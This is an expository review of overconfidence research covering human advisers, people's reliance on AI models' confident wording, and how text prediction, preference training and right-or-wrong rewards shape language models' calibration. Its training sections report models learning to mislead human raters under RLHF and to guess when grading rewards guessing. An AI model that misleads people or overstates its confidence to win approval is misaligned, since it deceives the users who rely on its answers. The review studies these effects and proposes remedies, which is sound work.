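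Five experiments tested the idea, using written descriptions, videos and a live interaction. Participants compared a confident person with a cautious one, before and after learning how each had performed. The second comparison matters more because a confident person can lose some of their initial advantage and still be preferred.

Before the results came out, participants preferred confident people to cautious ones, whether the confidence was in their words or their manner. After poor results, participants rated people who had put their confidence into words below the cautious ones, but still rated those who had shown it only through their manner above the cautious ones.

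A confident manner may go unpunished after a failure because it is deniable, meaning it isn't clearly tied to a specific claim, rather than because it is attractive. To test this, the researchers set up a case in which someone's manner clearly referred to a specific claim, as an enthusiastic nod does when it answers a direct question. The confident manner then harmed the person's reputation after a poor performance, which supports deniability over charm alone.

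These results help explain why overconfident people can do well even among sensible colleagues. Listeners punish false claims only if they learn the truth and can connect it to something the speaker committed to. At work, people often learn the truth late or never. When they do learn it, they may remember the colleague's confident manner better than her exact forecast.

### Advisers who compete for customers

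People who sell advice need to persuade customers before the customers know whether it is good. In experiments Joseph Radzevick and Moore reported in 2011, participants earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs and could buy help from one of four advisers. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. More confident advisers attracted more buyers, and advisers became more confident over the rounds. This increase disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser.

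In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers was stronger. An adviser who gave an honest 60% therefore risked losing customers to one who claimed 90%, even though buyers cared about accuracy and had money at stake.

In four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, published in 2021, Alex Van Zant found that people expressed more overconfidence when giving advice than when making private judgments, and that they continued even after recipients had punished them for it. The gap between their advice and their private beliefs widened when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent would benefit them.

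Van Zant concluded that advisers were promoting themselves strategically, and found no evidence that they had deceived themselves. In the Munich experiments, by contrast, the prospect of persuading someone raised people's private estimates. People may become somewhat surer themselves and then express even more confidence to their audience. Either way, advisers are likely to express more confidence to clients than they privately feel, and their private confidence may already be too high.

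### Overconfidence spreads within groups

People become overconfident partly because overconfidence is rewarded, but they also pick it up from one another. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies of overplacement. When the researchers randomly paired strangers to work together, the partners became more alike in how much they overrated themselves. In controlled experiments, seeing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident.

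People picked up overconfidence from their peers, but only from members of their own group. The effect carried over to different tasks and was still present days later. It also spread from one person to a second and then to a third, and people did not report being aware of it. Earlier research had suggested that a confident colleague might make others more modest, because people often respond to a dominant partner by becoming more submissive.

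Cheng and colleagues studied overplacement partly because earlier work was hard to interpret. In 1993, Paul Paese and Maryellen Kinnaly showed people the answers and confidence ratings of a fictitious peer. Those whose peer was confident but often wrong became more overconfident when they took the same test again. But they had also copied some of the peer's answers, so their new ratings may have reflected trust in the peer rather than a higher opinion of themselves. The same ambiguity arises when people copy an answer from a chatbot.

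### How people respond to a model's wording

A model's confident wording can influence people even when they have not seen its answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested people who spoke English and another language on difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. In every language, they relied on emphatic openings often enough to create a high risk of accepting wrong answers.

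Rathi and colleagues also had three models from 2024 answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in five languages and express certainty or doubt in each answer. When the models used strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure", OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong 49% of the time. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions than when it did not. The two Llama models showed no significant difference, so their strong expressions were almost useless as a guide to accuracy.

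The models' hedging matched the habits of each language. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think", compared with only about 4% in English. This did not necessarily make the Japanese answers safer, because the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. They may have had good reason, since Japanese speakers often hedge out of politeness. A developer therefore cannot make a model's uncertainty clear simply by translating English hedges.

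People relied even more on plain answers, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, than on emphatic ones. Rathi and colleagues found this in their own data and cite an earlier English study with the same result. This matters because models rarely express confidence unless asked, so a wrong answer such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" usually comes without a claim of confidence that might make the reader suspicious.

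### AI advice and saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked people about six visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. They chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

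In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could request it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know".

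| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

With no AI and no money at stake, average confidence was close to accuracy. With AI, the gap between them was about 66 points. People no longer saying "I don't know" could explain only a small part of the rise in confidence. Even if everyone who said it had reported zero confidence, average confidence for the remaining answers in the first row would have been only about 36.

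Under the payment rule, people should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with AI advice were 73.5% confident on average, so they usually had reason to answer, and their main mistake was being so confident. Based on the averages in the table, someone with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone without it.

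The data did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that money would lead people to say "I don't know" more often, but less so when AI was available. In the fourth experiment, where a reminder of the payments accompanied every question, money raised the share of "I don't know" from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Money also led people to request advice less often. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it. When no money was at stake, people who saw the advice said "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw none.

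Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things may reasonably trust one about a film, even if the researchers have chosen cases where it is wrong. The experiments clearly show how much people can lose when AI advice is wrong and nothing warns them. They are weaker evidence that following the advice was unreasonable, and they do not show what would happen if the advice were usually right.

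The experiments also varied whether advice was available but not how confident it sounded, so they can't show how much of the effect came from confident wording. People who were more confident in an answer they copied from a model may have trusted the model, as they may have trusted the fictitious peer, without thinking more highly of their own knowledge.

### When people learn that a model was wrong

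Feedback makes a large difference. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the experiments with AI advisers, the researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

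When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for the helpful assistants. People tended to trust the assistants from the start and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

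The questions were hard: students in an earlier test got 47% right when choosing between two options. Participants therefore often could not tell a good argument from a bad one. Assistants arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. In the last experiment, where everyone received feedback, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and other participants acting as advisers 65% of the time. A good track record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

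It's harder to say whether people lose more trust in a model after a wrong answer if it had claimed to be confident. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw sources or an indication of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was correct.

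The confidence and source indicators had small effects at first, which disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. If a high-confidence label raises trust and the difference disappears after an error, trust in the confident chatbot must have fallen further, but it did not end up any lower. This result resembles Kennedy and colleagues' more than those of the eyewitness studies. It also differs from what people predicted in interviews that Warren and colleagues conducted beforehand. Participants said a confident error would seriously damage their trust, and one expected never to use AI again.

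Because the confidence labels were written, Tenney and colleagues' theory might lead us to expect a net penalty for false confidence. The labels may have been too vague to be clearly false, which could explain why no such penalty was seen. Some interviewees thought a percentage meant the chance that the whole answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the source. Even under the first interpretation, a single error does not disprove a claim of 85% confidence. The labels may also have had too little influence at the start for any later penalty to be noticeable.

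People may also fail to notice that a model's confidence is miscalibrated. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 126 people worked with AI systems of different calibration levels, and most did not notice the miscalibration. Well-calibrated confidence scores can still help people who don't check them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and such scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%.

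Users seem to give a model little credit for admitting what it cannot answer. In principle, a system that refuses when it is unsure gives users a reason to trust the answers it does provide, but *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that people saw those answers as more confident. If users do not value refusals, a developer who makes a model more cautious may lose customers to a competitor, much as an honest adviser does.

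### Is fluent prose like a confident manner?

A model that communicates only in writing has no posture or tone of voice, but it writes fluent, well-organised answers. This fluency may suggest competence, much as a speaker's manner does, without committing to any level of confidence. This is an inference from separate lines of research, and none of these experiments tested it directly.

The comparison seems plausible for first impressions. People relied on plain answers more than on emphatic ones, so a model can seem reliable without saying it is sure. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with an AI assistant persuaded people much more than simply being told which answer was correct. But a conversation contains arguments as well as fluent prose, and an argument can persuade people for good reasons.

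The comparison between a speaker's loud voice and a model's fluency is weaker once people discover an error. A fluent answer always makes particular claims that a reader can check, while a loud voice may not be tied to any. Tenney and colleagues found that a confident manner stopped protecting speakers when it was clearly attached to a claim that turned out to be false. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, good prose did not make up for the unhelpful assistants' mistakes when people could see them. Fluency therefore probably helps a model most when nobody checks the answer, and some of the raters whose preferences developers use in training may not check.

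An experiment could test whether fluency helps a model in the way a confident manner helps a speaker. Participants would see the same wrong answer in three forms: as plain fluent prose, with a statement that the model is 95% sure, and with a statement of doubt. They would rate the model before and after learning that the answer was wrong. If fluency works like a confident manner, the plain version should be rated above the doubtful one both times, while the 95% version should fall below the doubtful one once participants learn of the error. If the plain version also fell below the doubtful one, fluency would give the model an early advantage but no deniability.

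## How does training make models overconfident, and can it correct them?

The first stage of training, text prediction, discourages overconfidence. The penalty for each token in the training text, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each token its true probability.

Suppose 70% of the passages that begin a certain way continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93, because its penalty is a little lower when the next word is "Canberra" (0.05 instead of 0.36) but much higher when it is "Sydney" (3.00 instead of 1.20).

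Early tests largely supported this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Both results concern models that are now obsolete and answers that fit in a single token.

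Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the finding to answers of any length. They asked each question many times, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with later training were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

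Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a base model that is overconfident on a set of questions. For each question, 70% of its answers have the same meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its log loss by making those answers slightly less likely, and training should find such an easy improvement. But because a model writes one token at a time, it can make this correction only if it can predict, before the first word, which answer it is likely to reach. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it asks for a sum the model has not yet worked out. The researchers proved one step of this argument and weaker versions of the others.

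A calibrated base model can still state falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of an obscure person's birthday in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model has no information about the date, a calibrated one spreads its probability across the whole year. The software then picks one date, which is almost certainly wrong, and the reply shows no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

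### Copying how people express confidence

A model trained to predict text learns to state the confidence a writer would state, rather than its own chance of being right. An expert who writes "I'm 95% sure it's Canberra" may be right 95% of the time when making such claims. A model that has learned the expert's phrases but only part of the expert's knowledge might be right 60% of the time when it makes them. It could therefore be overconfident even if every writer it copied was perfectly calibrated, and more so if they were overconfident.

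According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Miao Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models' stated confidence is too high partly because they imitate people in this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with this idea. The researchers asked the base version of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B, which had no preference training, to answer questions and state its confidence. It got 40% right, with an expected calibration error of 0.53. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 93%. The claim that base models are well calibrated therefore applies to their token probabilities and repeated answers, and may be badly wrong about the confidence they state.

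Copying human text explains models' emphatic wording less well. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models with preference training did the reverse.

### What reward models prefer

Listeners favour confident speakers, for the reasons given in the previous section. If raters also favour confident answers when they compare a model's responses, a reward model could learn that preference, and training with it could make the model answer more confidently.

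*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a better and a worse answer. The researchers added a random confidence score to each answer, high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when it came with a high confidence score, even if it was the worse answer. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

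These tests included an instruction that asked for a confidence rating and explained the scale, and the preference was weaker without that instruction. But reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt in words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure".

Zhou and colleagues traced the bias to the human choices used in training. Raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty, so a model trained on their choices would learn to leave out "I think", but not necessarily to add "I'm certain".

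### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Leng and colleagues trained two small models to find out. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six sets of questions that the model answered without reasoning first. Before preference training, the model had already been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
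|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary preference training | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Preference training with some requests for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a corrected score | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Preference training mostly made this model's calibration slightly better, although Leng and colleagues say it made calibration worse. Across the six sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, the calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. If all of the error was overconfidence, average stated confidence in the table rose from about 94% to 95%, while accuracy rose by more. The other model, Mistral 7B, fits their account better because its error rose on five of the six sets when it answered directly, though never by more than 1.7 percentage points. Both models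 were already far too confident before preference training.

The third row is better evidence for their account. Here the researchers asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-question training prompts, so the biased reward model had ratings to score. The trained model's stated confidence rose to nearly 100%, and its AUROC fell almost to 0.5, the level of guessing. Reward models' bias can clearly produce overconfidence when training includes confidence ratings, but it seems to have contributed little to the overconfidence of models trained without them.

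Preference training has a clearer effect on token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Llama and Mistral models through each stage of training, with 22,267 questions per stage. The models' output probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, and the number of confident errors rose by as much as 13.7 times. Such counts can exaggerate the change, because a small general rise in confidence may push many errors over the cutoff for being counted as confident. But the direction of the change agrees with *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which found that stated confidence in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

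Later training also introduces the conversational format, which may itself raise confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

### Confidence without ambition

Even a slight preference among raters for confident answers could make a model sound confident very consistently. If raters chose the confident version of an answer over a hedged one 60% of the time, a standard reward model would learn to score the confident version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model trained only to maximise this score would sound confident every time, not just 60% of the time.

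Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With the usual form of penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a confident answer by *e* raised to the power 0.41/*β*, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If confident and hedged answers are equally common at first and *β* is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model sounds confident 98% of the time. Real reward models score many other things, so this shows only how much a mild preference could change the model's behaviour.

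The calculation does not require the model to want anything. Selection can work the same way on people. In the experiments described in the previous section, advisers became more confident when they had to compete for customers. Some probably did so deliberately, to sell more advice. But if customers left the hesitant advisers, who then went out of business, the remaining advisers would be more confident on average even though nobody had changed or sought status.

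Preference training resembles this second process, except that it changes a single model instead of removing some competitors. The model may keep the resulting habit even when no rater is present. By contrast, a person who exaggerates on purpose can stop when there is nothing to gain, as Van Zant's advisers apparently did when they judged privately.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what preference training does when raters cannot easily check the answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. A confident tone may have contributed, but answers can also become more persuasive in other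 ways, such as through better-sounding arguments.

### Why guessing pays

Reinforcement learning on graded tasks can also encourage overconfidence, even though it does not depend on raters' tastes. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that says "I don't know" also gets nothing, so a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models continue to invent facts after training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The benchmarks that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Nine of the ten popular ones the researchers examined marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could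 still score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both can answer 60 correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The guessing model ranks higher, with 70 points to 60. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, it would rank lower, with 40 points to 60.

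Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the calculation gives:

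| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

This argument concerns what a model should do to get the best score, and it does not measure how much of real models' behaviour comes from such grading. It also explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence, because an ordinary right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the percentage a model reports.

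### Why right-or-wrong rewards narrow the answers

The same reward does, however, affect confidence estimates based on a model's output. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and these figures match each answer's chance of being right. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Always giving A would raise its accuracy to 60%, so a reward for right answers favours doing that. Someone who asked the model the same question ten times would then get A every time, which looks like 100% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

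This is a sensible way to score points, but it destroys the calibration that text prediction had produced. It may help explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained further after text prediction were overconfident when their confidence was measured from repeated answers.

Stated confidence can rise too, even when the reward ignores it. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. These figures imply that the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time, up from about 93% before training, and that the error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

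*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only by raising accuracy. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

A model's confidence can still be informative after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they reasoned about a problem. In models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning predicted success poorly, but confidence after reasoning predicted it better than in models trained by the other methods tested. A developer who measured confidence only before the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model's confidence doesn't help predict whether it is right.

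### Rewarding honest confidence

If training rewards ignore confidence or favour high confidence, developers can change the reward. The Brier score makes a suitable penalty. Someone whose chance of being right is *p*, and who reports a confidence of *q*, has an expected penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The reported confidence affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If the chance of being right is 60%, reporting 100% gives an average penalty of 0.40, while reporting 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible.

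A model trained only to minimise this penalty could reduce it to zero by giving an answer it was certain was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore combine the two rewards, giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one that is certain to be wrong earns nothing. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

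Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. With log loss as the penalty, a model that accurately reports a 60% chance of being right would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Some rewards meant to improve calibration do not favour honest percentages. The corrected score used by Leng and colleagues, for example, adds a bonus proportional to the stated confidence minus 50% when an answer scores above a running average, and subtracts one when it scores below. If an answer is even slightly more likely to score above the average than below it, and the possible gains and losses are the same size, the model does best by stating 100%. The score reduced calibration error in their experiments, but a model that maximised it would state only 0% or 100%.

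### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their combined reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack necessary information. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the right-or-wrong reward, both alone and paired with a classifier, a second language model trained to predict whether each answer was right.

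| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six unfamiliar sets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also improved discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. The model had therefore learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just lowering its confidence on every answer by the same amount.

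On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half that of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but 0.21 is still large. The AUROC was 0.68, nearly as high as on HotpotQA, so the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, and the error came mainly from the overall level of confidence. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Calibration may have been worse on unfamiliar questions partly because missing paragraphs are an obvious warning sign in the HotpotQA questions, while a question about an obscure fact has no such sign. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022, when they trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

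Training on mathematics gave similar results. The combined reward reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. On other subjects, it reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. In one version, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty. On other subjects, this version had the lowest calibration error, 0.18, but also the lowest accuracy, 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the base model.

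Damani and colleagues had paired the combined reward with instructions to reason about uncertainty, so they also tested each separately. Adding the instructions to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without the instructions. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training.

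Researchers have since varied the method. During supervised fine-tuning, *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to different confidence levels. The trained model could also express its confidence in forms it had not practised, but how far this extends to complex conversations is unknown. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

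Proper scoring rules have not worked as well on people. Moore and Healy paid their students according to one, and the students' ranges were still too narrow. Payment rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, but it cannot correct beliefs that are too certain. In training, each scored answer also changes the model, so the reward can change both how the model's confidence depends on the question and how accurately the model reports it.

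### Recalibrating a trained model

Developers can also leave the earlier training stages unchanged and reduce the model's overconfidence afterwards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further round of fine-tuning that takes calibration into account. This fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of several models from 14–20% to 2–7% without harming their performance.

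Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may sometimes be enough to correct overconfidence, because it uses log loss, as text prediction does. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that it restored calibration in Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while fine-tuning on the original answers reduced it to 83.1%.

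But fine-tuning can also damage a model's confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure, and found that calibration could change considerably after a single pass through the training examples. Repeating the training with a different random starting point also changed the results. A developer who fine-tunes a recalibrated model would therefore have to check its calibration again.

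All of these repairs are easiest when someone can check the answers. A Brier reward can't be calculated without knowing whether an answer was right, and many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to accept a job, have no answer key. Leng and colleagues avoid this problem by using the reward model's score in place of a correct answer. That teaches a model to be confident when raters would approve of its answer, but Wen and colleagues found that raters often approve of wrong answers.

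## Why does overconfidence survive feedback?

People get feedback on their abilities from exam marks, sales figures and lost games. If they were overconfident only because they lacked information about themselves, enough feedback should eliminate their overconfidence. Tournament chess is a good test of this because every player has a public rating that rises and falls with results.

The usual rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts how two players will score against each other, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated *D* points above an opponent, the expected score per game is

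1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. A player who does better than the formula predicts gains rating points, and one who does worse loses them.

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. On average, the players thought they were 89 rating points better than their ratings showed. A player who really was 89 points stronger than an opponent would be expected to score about 63% in games between them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of the players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

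Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, and top players were about right. Luck could explain part of this pattern, because a low rating is partly the result of bad luck, so some low-rated players are better than their ratings. But by the same reasoning, top players should have placed themselves below their ratings, and they did not. Luck also can't explain why the average claim was 89 points too high.

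### Did the players expect to improve?

A rating takes time to catch up with ability. In a common version of the system, each game changes a player's rating by 20 times the difference between her actual and expected scores. A player who is underrated by 89 points and faces opponents with her own rating will gain about 2.5 points per game at first and need about 25 games to close half the gap. A child who has been studying hard may therefore be right to say that her rating is too low.

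When Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. If the claims had been accurate and everyone had played often, about half should have reached it, because ratings fluctuate around a player's true ability. Those who played only a few games had little chance of getting there, so some who fell short may still have been right about their ability. But 11.3% is far below half, and people who have played for 19 years seldom improve quickly. Some players may have been thinking of how well they would soon play, in which case they were overconfident about their progress instead of their present ability.

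When people predict their results in a single event, they have no time to improve. Before a tournament began, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked chess and poker players to predict their results, and the players expected to do better than they did. *Unskilled and optimistic* also reports overconfident predictions from players who knew how their skill compared with others'. People can apparently know their level and still expect to play better than usual.

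A little experience can even create overconfidence. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which complete beginners were not overconfident but became so after a little learning, and their skill caught up with their confidence only later.

### Managers who remember better results

People can stay overconfident despite feedback if they forget it. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied the managers of a chain of food and drink shops. Every quarter, the company ranks its managers, pays them bonuses based on rank, and sends every manager the full ranking. In late 2015, the researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct prediction.

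Of the managers, 47% predicted a better result than they got, and 17% predicted a worse one. This could have been bad luck, so the researchers also used earlier rankings to work out the most likely result for each of 77 managers with long enough records. Compared with these forecasts, 48% were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Experience did not seem to help. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted correctly 35.2% of the time, and newer ones 35.7%.

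A manager ranked in the bottom fifth one quarter had a 43% chance of being there again the next, so she could reasonably blame luck for part of a bad quarter. But over two years, good and bad luck should largely cancel out.

The researchers then asked the managers to recall their rank in a table they had received about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the correct one. The best performers remembered their ranks quite accurately. The others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers who remembered a better rank than they had achieved were especially likely to make overconfident predictions.

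Huffman and colleagues consider this evidence that managers wanted to remember doing well. If managers had forgotten their results and guessed something near the middle, the best performers would have remembered doing worse than they did, but they remembered accurately. A simpler explanation for their accuracy is that the company held parties for top-ranked managers, which would make a high rank easier to remember. The parties would not explain why the other managers' errors were so one-sided.

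### From motive to memory to forecast

The proposed explanation is that people forget bad results, or remember them as better than they were, because they want to think well of themselves or need confidence to keep working hard. On this account, they then forecast honestly from memories that are too favourable. Forecasting from what they remember can be perfectly rational, since anyone who remembered four good quarters and one bad one would expect another good one.

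On this account, bad news should change people's beliefs at first, but the effect should fade. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) found that it did fade, while good news had a lasting effect. Huffman and colleagues add that participants accurately remembered their feedback on a test of cognitive ability at first, but their memories were biased a month later. Rewarding people for accurate beliefs weakened the pattern, as we would expect if they had been letting themselves forget.

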